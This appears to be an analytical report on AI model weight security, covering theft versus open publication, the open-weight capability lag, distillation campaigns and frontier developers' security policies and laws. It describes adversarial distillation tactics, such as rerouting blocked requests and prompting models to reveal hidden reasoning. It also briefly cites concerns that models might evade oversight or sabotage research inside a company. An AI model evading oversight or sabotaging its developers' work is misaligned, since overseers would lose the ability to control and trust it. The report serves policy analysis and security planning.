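| Preventing the thief state from attacking others or watching its citizens | Fails against that state, apart from any delay | Fails against every state with the chips to run the model |
| Keeping a lead in AI research | Partly fails, though the thief may lack the methods and chips | Fails for that model, though the developer may keep a lead on the next |
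| Earning money from a hosted model | Mostly works | Works less well, because others can offer the same model |

Zuckerberg's argument works when the developer's main fear is a leading state that wants the model, can steal it and has the chips to use it. In that case, it gives good reason to doubt that withholding the weights will preserve a national lead for long. But it doesn't justify publishing in general, because a developer may worry more about people who could download a model but could never steal one.

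Whether anyone else can steal the weights matters as much as whether a state can. If a criminal group can break in, withholding the weights protects much less against criminals, and the group has more reason than a state to sell copies. Security that stops criminals and disgruntled employees (SL3 on RAND's scale) is therefore worth having even if an intelligence service could still get through. It would keep the weights from most terrorists and criminals as long as the state that stole them also kept them from those groups.

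## How long does withholding last when others can catch up or copy?

Withholding a model's weights delays other people's access to its capabilities. The delay ends as soon as someone steals or leaks the weights, or a competitor copies the model by distillation or builds an equally good one through its own research. Weight security can postpone theft and leaks, but not distillation or independent research.

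### How far behind are downloadable models?

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in a downloadable one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch compares models on an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best downloadable model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The four-month lag is the average of these gaps. This method favours downloadable models, because Epoch recalculated the index many times with resampled test results and counted a downloadable model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When Epoch instead required the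 downloadable model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each needing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it. The second uses simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven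 months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

Epoch AI has since tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Its *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was also about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

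The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in hacking. Its report cites a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. This finding is compatible with Epoch's result, because a model can match a rival at one task and still trail it on average. So a developer that withholds a model because of one dangerous ability needs to know the lag for that ability, which may be shorter or longer than the average.

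### Why the lag for a new model is uncertain

These estimates measure how old a closed model is when a downloadable one matches it, not how long the newest closed model will stay ahead. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Downloadable models might take much more or much less than 3.4 months to reach 60.

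AISI similarly warns that its results do not show whether downloadable models will repeat the unusually sharp jumps in hacking ability seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

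The true lag may also be longer than estimated. Epoch notes that downloadable models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may worsen the models' results and so exaggerate the gap. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated downloadable models, because it did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of them.

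Epoch's figures also leave out closed models that lack enough public test results, and companies do not always release their best models. A developer may have a model for months before outsiders can test anything similar. For weight security, the delay starts when the weights are created, because a thief can take them from then on.

### How distillation differs from theft

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that developers now often use distillation to produce training data. They send many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher) and train their own model (the student) on the answers.

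Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Google does with its Gemini Flash models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which Toner describes as using a company's service to train a competing model in breach of the company's terms. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

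Someone who steals weights has a finished model, but someone who distils a model still needs a student model and the chips and staff to train it. Toner says a developer cannot use distillation to steal a model wholesale, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building its own.

Distillation also requires different defences from weight theft. A company that distils a rival's model uses the same public service as ordinary customers, so isolated storage and limits on outgoing data do not stop it. The model's owner has to look for suspicious accounts instead, and strict checks can block legitimate customers. Keeping a model internal largely removes the problem, because outsiders cannot collect its answers. Hosted access therefore makes it easier for competitors to catch up, even if the weights are perfectly secure.

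### What the September 2026 advisory alleged

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued the US government's most detailed accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, on 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

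According to the agencies, the companies got around regional restrictions through "transfer stations", a grey market of services that forward requests and hide their origin. When an American company blocked one route, the software switched to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes prompts that asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract reasoning that the provider normally hides.

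The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. They consider DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. They also allege that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The Next Web points out that the agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not say it directed them. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

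Part of the advisory is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. R1 came out early that year, so DeepSeek could have used those two models for later versions of V3 but not for the original R1. This doesn't refute the broader accusation, which American companies had already made from their own records.

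### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Most of the disagreement is about how much distillation helps others catch up. The Frontier Model Forum says it can transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one "with minimal performance loss". That describes the technique in general, and a company distilling its own model has advantages an outsider lacks, such as unrestricted access to the larger model. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios claimed only that distillation let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

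Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She told senators that Chinese researchers are innovative and that public information does not show how much distillation contributes. Her view conflicts with that of the agencies, which described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The agencies wrote five months later and may have had secret evidence, but they were also making a case against the companies.

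The number of exchanges shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much it improved their models. Billions of tokens are very little compared with the trillions of words in a leading model's training data. But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect late in training, as it did when Stanford turned LLaMA into Alpaca, although most of Alpaca's knowledge came from LLaMA's earlier training.

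A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that distillation shortens the lag, but not an estimate of how much. Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. If a host's filters reliably block answers about pathogens, a competitor cannot collect those answers to train on, although it may still copy general skills in reasoning or programming.

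The measured lag already includes any effect of distillation, since some of the downloadable models in the comparison come from the accused companies. Stopping distillation could therefore lengthen the lag. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

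### Stolen research knowledge

A competitor can also catch up by learning how a model was built. In a July 2026 report, RAND warns that an adversary could save years of work by stealing "algorithmic insights", the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train.

According to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If a developer's private methods let it train a model with a quarter of the computing power its competitors need, and public research advanced at that average rate, competitors with the same hardware budget would take about 16 months to find equivalent methods. Theft would shorten this lag by providing the methods at once, although one stolen method is unlikely to reduce the computing power needed by that much.

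Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it exists in many places, including code, messages and employees' memories. The specialists in RAND's study thought that every class of attacker, even amateurs, had a good chance of succeeding by spying through people or exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. The most useful protection is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. RAND expects this to disrupt daily work more than securing weights does, because researchers normally make progress by talking to one another.

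Some knowledge also moves legally when researchers change employers, as Toner observes. Suppliers are another weak point. In the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which provides training data to leading American AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models.

### Calculating the expected delay

A simple formula shows how theft and the lag combine. Let *L* be the time in years until others have an equivalent model without stealing the weights, and let λ (lambda) be the average number of successful thefts per year. If λ is constant, the probability that nobody has stolen the weights by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Adding up this probability over the period from 0 to *L* gives the expected delay:

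(1 − e^(−λ*L*)) / λ

The table compares theft rates of 0.5 per year (one theft every two years on average) and 3 per year (one every four months on average). Both rates are illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

| Lag (*L*) | Expected delay if λ = 0.5 | Expected delay if λ = 3 | Gain from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.7 months | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| 7 months | 6.1 months | 3.3 months | 2.8 months |
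| 24 months | 15.2 months | 4.0 months | 11.2 months |

Better weight security adds most when the developer has a long lead. With a four-month lead, reducing the theft rate λ from 3 to 0.5 per year adds little more than a month to the expected delay, because competitors will soon catch up anyway. With a 24-month lead, the same reduction adds almost a year. At the higher rate, even an endless lead would give an expected delay of only four months, because the delay can't average more than 1/λ.

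A developer can therefore gain more from protecting an ability that nobody else is close to having than one that rivals will soon publish. The length of the lead, *L*, grows if rivals also secure their weights and decline to publish them, which is one reason Google DeepMind wants such precautions widely adopted.

The calculation leaves out several things. The rate of theft probably isn't constant, because more attackers will try once they hear about a model, and a developer may improve its defences after an attempt. *L* is also uncertain, and a thief who learns from the weights may help others catch up sooner.

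The rate also depends on whose access the developer wants to delay. An amateur's chance of stealing the weights may be close to zero while a leading intelligence service's is high. For people who could never steal the weights, the relevant rate is how often a stolen or leaked copy reaches them. Suppose thieves take three copies a year on average and one copy in ten becomes public immediately. With a 24-month lag, the first thief has the model after an average of four months, while people who cannot steal it wait an average of about 18 months.

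### What a few months are worth

A few months can be valuable to people defending computer systems. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have similarly capable models without safeguards. Defenders get this advantage each time developers withhold a new model.

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals with a new model would carry out ten serious break-ins a month. Delaying their access by four months would prevent 40. If defenders also used those months to halve the success rate of later attacks, they would prevent another 60 over the following year. Defenders' work during a delay can therefore prevent more break-ins than the delay itself.

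Organisations without access to the best models, or without the staff to act on what the models find, gain much less from the preparation time. Defenders also have to get fixes to users quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, so the model could use them to identify the flaws in the older version.

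When the delay ends, the capability may also become cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Criminals already use downloadable models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

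For biological weapons, four months is short compared with the time it takes to stockpile equipment, improve disease surveillance or develop a vaccine. The delay still prevents attacks by anyone who would have acted during those months, but a terrorist group that plans over several years could wait. A developer worried about such a group needs a much longer lead, which makes the security of the weights more important.

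The value of a lead to a company or country racing to build better AI depends on how fast the field is moving. A four-month lead is modest if progress is slow, but it is worth more if the newest model speeds up research on its successor, because the developer can use that model to extend the lead.

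## Which company policies and laws tie weight security to capability?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that calls for stronger security as models become more capable. The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, and their own leaders decide whether a model's security is good enough. The policies differ in which thieves each company aims to stop and what it will do if it cannot stop them.

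### Google's security levels

Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. For each one, Google recommends a minimum security level, numbered to match RAND's scale.

| Critical capability level | Security level | Google's reasons |
|---|---|---|
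| **Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:** the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging. But the people the model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves. |
| **Hacking:** the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm, so stricter security is probably not worth its cost to innovation. |
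| **Manipulation (exploratory):** the model can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways. |
| **Accelerating AI research:** people have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones. But the acceleration would depend on whole systems of models and workflows, not on one set of weights. |
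| **Automating AI research:** the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities, perhaps with catastrophic results. |

Google's own "2+" level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider risk, and round-the-clock incident response. At level 3, Google might add measures that stop anyone from getting access alone. At level 4, it might also isolate the weights and strengthen data-centre security. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures, so a model at Google's level 3 need not have every protection that RAND lists at SL3.

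Google assigns only 2+ to a model that could help people make biological weapons because the model would mainly help people with modest resources. Google thinks these people are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as a major criminal group (OC3) could. But a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, making them available to people who could never have broken in. The additional measures in 2+ offer some protection against this, since Google also intends them to address well-resourced criminals.

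Google accepts that states might want a model that could help with hacking, but it does not recommend security designed to stop them. It expects defenders to use AI too, and it judges that the drawbacks of stricter protection would be too great. For a model that can automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even if this substantially hinders innovation.

A model reaches Google's critical level for accelerating AI research only after people have used it to speed up AI progress, so its weights could have weaker protection while this is happening. Google tries to reduce this risk with early-warning tests and "alert thresholds", which prompt a closer assessment before a model reaches a critical level. It also plans to track how quickly its own research is advancing. But it performs the full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, and staff may already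 have been using the model for some time by then.

Google has also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. One covers models that might understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Google requires only adequate security for these models and does not specify a numbered security level.

### How Google can proceed without meeting the level

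Inadequate security can, in principle, stop Google from developing a model as well as releasing it. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google considers the risk of further development or deployment acceptable only if it judges the weights adequately secured.

However, Google can judge the security adequate without reaching the recommended level. It gives two examples:

- Its security matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities or risks have.
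- The benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Suppose Google and two other companies each have a model that can automate AI research, and all three protect it at level 2+. The matching rule would let Google continue developing its model, even though Google recommends level 4. The rule has some logic, because a thief who failed to steal Google's model could steal a similar one from another company. But if every company used the rule, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve.

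Google's rule on publication allows it to give up weight security altogether. The company sets no capability level above which it would never publish, so the decision depends on how it weighs the benefits and risks at the time. It may also apply less security than it recommends when a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker protection.

Google makes these judgements itself. If it finds that a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share relevant information with the government.

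### Why one company's security has limited value

Google writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them, and otherwise "of limited social utility". It repeats the point for level 4, the strictest level it recommends. Google DeepMind had already called security a collective-action problem in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025): everyone benefits if all developers act, but a developer acting alone achieves much less. It urged developers to work towards common standards early because strong security takes time to build.

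When several companies have equally capable models, better security at one of them can do little to reduce the chance that a thief gets such a model. As an example with invented figures, suppose there are five such companies, and a thief has an independent 10% chance each year of stealing each one's model. The chance that the thief gets at least one in a year is about 41%. If one company reduces its own risk to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 35%. If all five do so, it falls to about 5%.

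Better security at one company could help even less in practice, because a thief who finds that company well defended may put more effort into the others. But the need for collective action is a weaker excuse for poor security at a company with a clear lead, because the thief can't steal a comparable model elsewhere.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's September 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment made weight security a condition for building such models.

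Anthropic (2026) explains that its original policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company had to introduce a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what more capable models would require.

In October 2024 Anthropic described how it planned to protect weights under ASL-3. Employees would no longer have standing, highly privileged access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, they would get temporary access after justifying each request, confirming it with a hardware device and getting another employee's approval. Researchers would use tools that did not give direct access to the weights. The company also planned to plant fake weights to detect intruders and to sweep its premises for surveillance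 devices. It called these plans non-binding.

In the same month, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its ASL-2 security standard. It reasoned that its ASL-2 models had not reached potentially harmful capabilities, but it still considered distillation a concern for more capable models.

### How Anthropic treated insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for some of its models and narrowed the range of attackers the standard had to stop. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

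Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons in its record of past changes. For biological and similar weapons, the company was mainly concerned that many people would get a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that worked on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it was mainly worried that the models themselves would sabotage work inside the company.

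The argument about numbers is weak because a single employee who published stolen weights could also give many people a model without safeguards. One recipient was enough to make LLaMA available to everyone. Anthropic may still have been right that a jailbreak was more likely, but the company cannot recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Google recommends its 2+ level for a similar danger but includes insiders among the attackers that level should address. The two companies therefore disagree about whether a model that could help people make biological weapons needs protection from skilled employees.

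### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, in which it no longer promises to meet a fixed standard regardless of what competitors do.

It is hard to tell when a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and its results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

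The same difficulty affects the threshold for automating AI research. Also in February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A rule that ties security to capability is hard to enforce if it is unclear whether a model has reached the relevant capability.

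The company also thought that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection. It cited RAND's doubts about SL5 as an example. It could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

To justify the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

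### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the industry

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, covers weight security at three levels of capability. The table summarises the parts relevant to theft.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
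|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, probably with security around SL4 |
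| Automate AI research, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Carry out ambitious security research, and keep central records of AI development that AI can search for threats | Make the same case for teams backed by leading states, probably with security around SL4, and for malicious insiders |

The last two columns differ greatly. ASL-3 does not cover insiders whom a state has compromised, while RAND designed SL4 to stop standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. For a model that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic therefore recommends much stronger security than it promises to provide. Anthropic says it will discuss such gaps in its Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months.

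Even the recommended level, RAND's SL4, may be too low to stop the strongest attackers. Anthropic wants developers of models that automate AI research to withstand teams backed by leading states. But SL4 does not cover those states' highest-priority operations, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

Anthropic's recommendations for weight security cover only attackers who are not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. If two countries joined such a regime, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A political agreement could therefore lower the level of security a developer needs, even if its model stayed the same.

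The recommendations for AI research are also much stricter about insiders than ASL-3 is. They include controls that would prevent even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff from using a model to cause a catastrophe.

### When Anthropic would delay a model

Anthropic still promises to delay AI development and deployment if its safeguards are inadequate, but only in two situations:

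- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk.

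If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

These promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model could cross it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or by helping to double the overall rate of AI progress. Neither promise would apply to a model that could help create new biological weapons but fell short of this threshold, however easy its weights were to steal.

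In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the threshold if AI tools made research much faster but overall progress stayed constant or slowed because of other obstacles. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI progress leads to still faster progress. But someone who stole a model that fell short for this reason could still use it to speed up their own research.

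Anthropic can still delay a model in other circumstances, and says it would strongly consider doing so. In November 2026, for example, it postponed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment with human values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

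During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number suggests that there was a lot to fix, but it does not show how secure the company is now, because many issues may have been minor and nobody knows how many remain.

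Mathur reports that Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay is therefore an example of security holding up development as well as release.

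thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei responded with a list of costly choices the company had made, including delaying Mythos. Calvin is right about the written policy, since Anthropic says that it cannot commit to its industry recommendations alone. The delays show that the company will sometimes act alone anyway, but outsiders can no longer predict when it will do so from the policy.

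### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical. It rules out deploying a High model until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

OpenAI requires security controls once a model reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer. Google recommends level 4 security at a higher threshold, full automation, so OpenAI's controls should begin earlier, though they may not be as strong.

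AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This omission became important on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already paused some internal work on Astra in August because the model might be at the Critical level, so inadequate controls affected development.

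The requirement to "sufficiently" minimise risk leaves OpenAI to decide how much security is enough. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

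### From voluntary policies to law

Governments are starting to require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, which cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act as examples. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a legal summary that Mondaq published in April 2026.

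Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The document has a section on security, as well as risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still bases its approach on its Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

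Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi, Calvin criticizes it as weaker than the company's main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If so, the framework leaves out an important period for weight security, because a thief can steal a model while only the company's staff are using it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit.

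*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and independent testing. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could then block its training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Under such a law, a company that could not protect its weights might have to stop development even if its competitors continued.

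A federal law could also weaken existing duties. Calvin's list includes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He objects that it would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's models. In thezvi's view, the bill was not clearly better than no law, given how much state law it would have overridden.

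## How should weak security change the decision to release, withhold or build?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each decided how well they ought to guard a dangerous model. They are less clear about what to do when they cannot guard it that well. A developer in that position could follow one of four rules:

- Release more models, because withholding fails anyway.
- Keep the release threshold where it is, and raise security as models become more capable.
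- Do not train or store a model that the developer cannot guard.
- Set the threshold according to which attackers matter and whether the developer can stop them.

The rules disagree only about models that are dangerous enough to be worth withholding.

### Release more because withholding fails

Mark Zuckerberg came close to this rule in July 2024, when he argued that China would steal closed models anyway. The rule is attractive because withholding has drawbacks whether or not it works. In their July 2026 letter, NVIDIA and other companies argue that open weights let organisations control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that a country with open models need not fear another government switching off its AI overnight. If thieves will take the weights anyway, withholding them gives up these benefits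 without keeping the weights secure.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits advanced AI is easily stolen, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". This is a little unfair, since Zuckerberg thinks China will get the models either way and wants other people to benefit too. But releasing the weights also gives them to terrorists and criminals who could never have stolen them. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that locking a pistol in a cabinet differs from leaving it on the table, even if the lock can fail. He was writing about safeguards that make a model refuse requests, but the comparison applies to weights at least as well.

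Publishing weights is also irreversible, as the companies behind the July letter accept. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi worried that Meta's openness would pressure other developers to proceed even when doing so was unsafe.

Zuckerberg himself said on a podcast in 2024 that open release might not be safe after a significant change in AI capabilities, according to Fortune (2025). The argument from theft cannot justify this limit on release, because a state could steal the more dangerous model too and would want it more. The limit needs another justification, such as the harm that people other than the thief could do with the model.

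*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, defends a similar policy with an argument that doesn't depend on weights being stolen. It argues against spending political effort on restricting open weights now, because governments will act after the first serious incident. AI is likely to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small. The essay acknowledges that a small attack might not come first, because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast. A ban after an attack would also leave existing copies in circulation, and people could keep improving them. The policy therefore works only if the models published before the warning can't cause a catastrophe.

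### Keep the threshold and raise security

The policies of the three leading companies mostly follow this rule. The reasoning is that a developer's security doesn't affect how dangerous a model is to publish. If a published model would help terrorists make a pathogen, it would do so however well the developer had guarded its servers. Weak security is therefore a reason to improve security rather than to change the threshold.

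Anthropic's policy of May 2025 shows how a fixed threshold can rule out releasing a model's weights. Before deploying a model that could significantly help people make biological weapons, the company had to test the model's safeguards with simulated attacks and show that attackers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic noted that a model might be unable to pass these tests if the company released the weights, because people could probably remove the safeguards by further training.

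Raising security in step with capability has worked at least once, by the developer's own assessment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost, and that its policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards. It had expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. The standard does not cover targeted attacks by states.

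The rule gives little guidance when a developer cannot improve security fast enough. Preparing buildings and chips that could keep out a leading state may take years, while a new model can arrive in months. A developer that keeps its threshold and promises better security still has a dangerous model on servers that a state can break into. If it keeps training stronger models, its security may never catch up.

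### Do not build what the developer cannot guard

The surest way to prevent the theft of model weights is not to create them. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company would first look for a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was adequate, it would delete the weights.

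The company also promised not to train another model of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place. It would monitor a model during pre-training and pause if the model matched the one that needed protection. It compared the models by "effective compute", a measure of the resources that went into training. The company could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the safeguards for public use were not ready.

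A rule like this covers the months before release. It also gives managers a reason to fund security early, because weak security could pause a training run and leave costly chips idle.

But deletion may come too late, because a thief may already have a copy. Anthropic expected to need to delete weights only rarely, because temporary protections were available.

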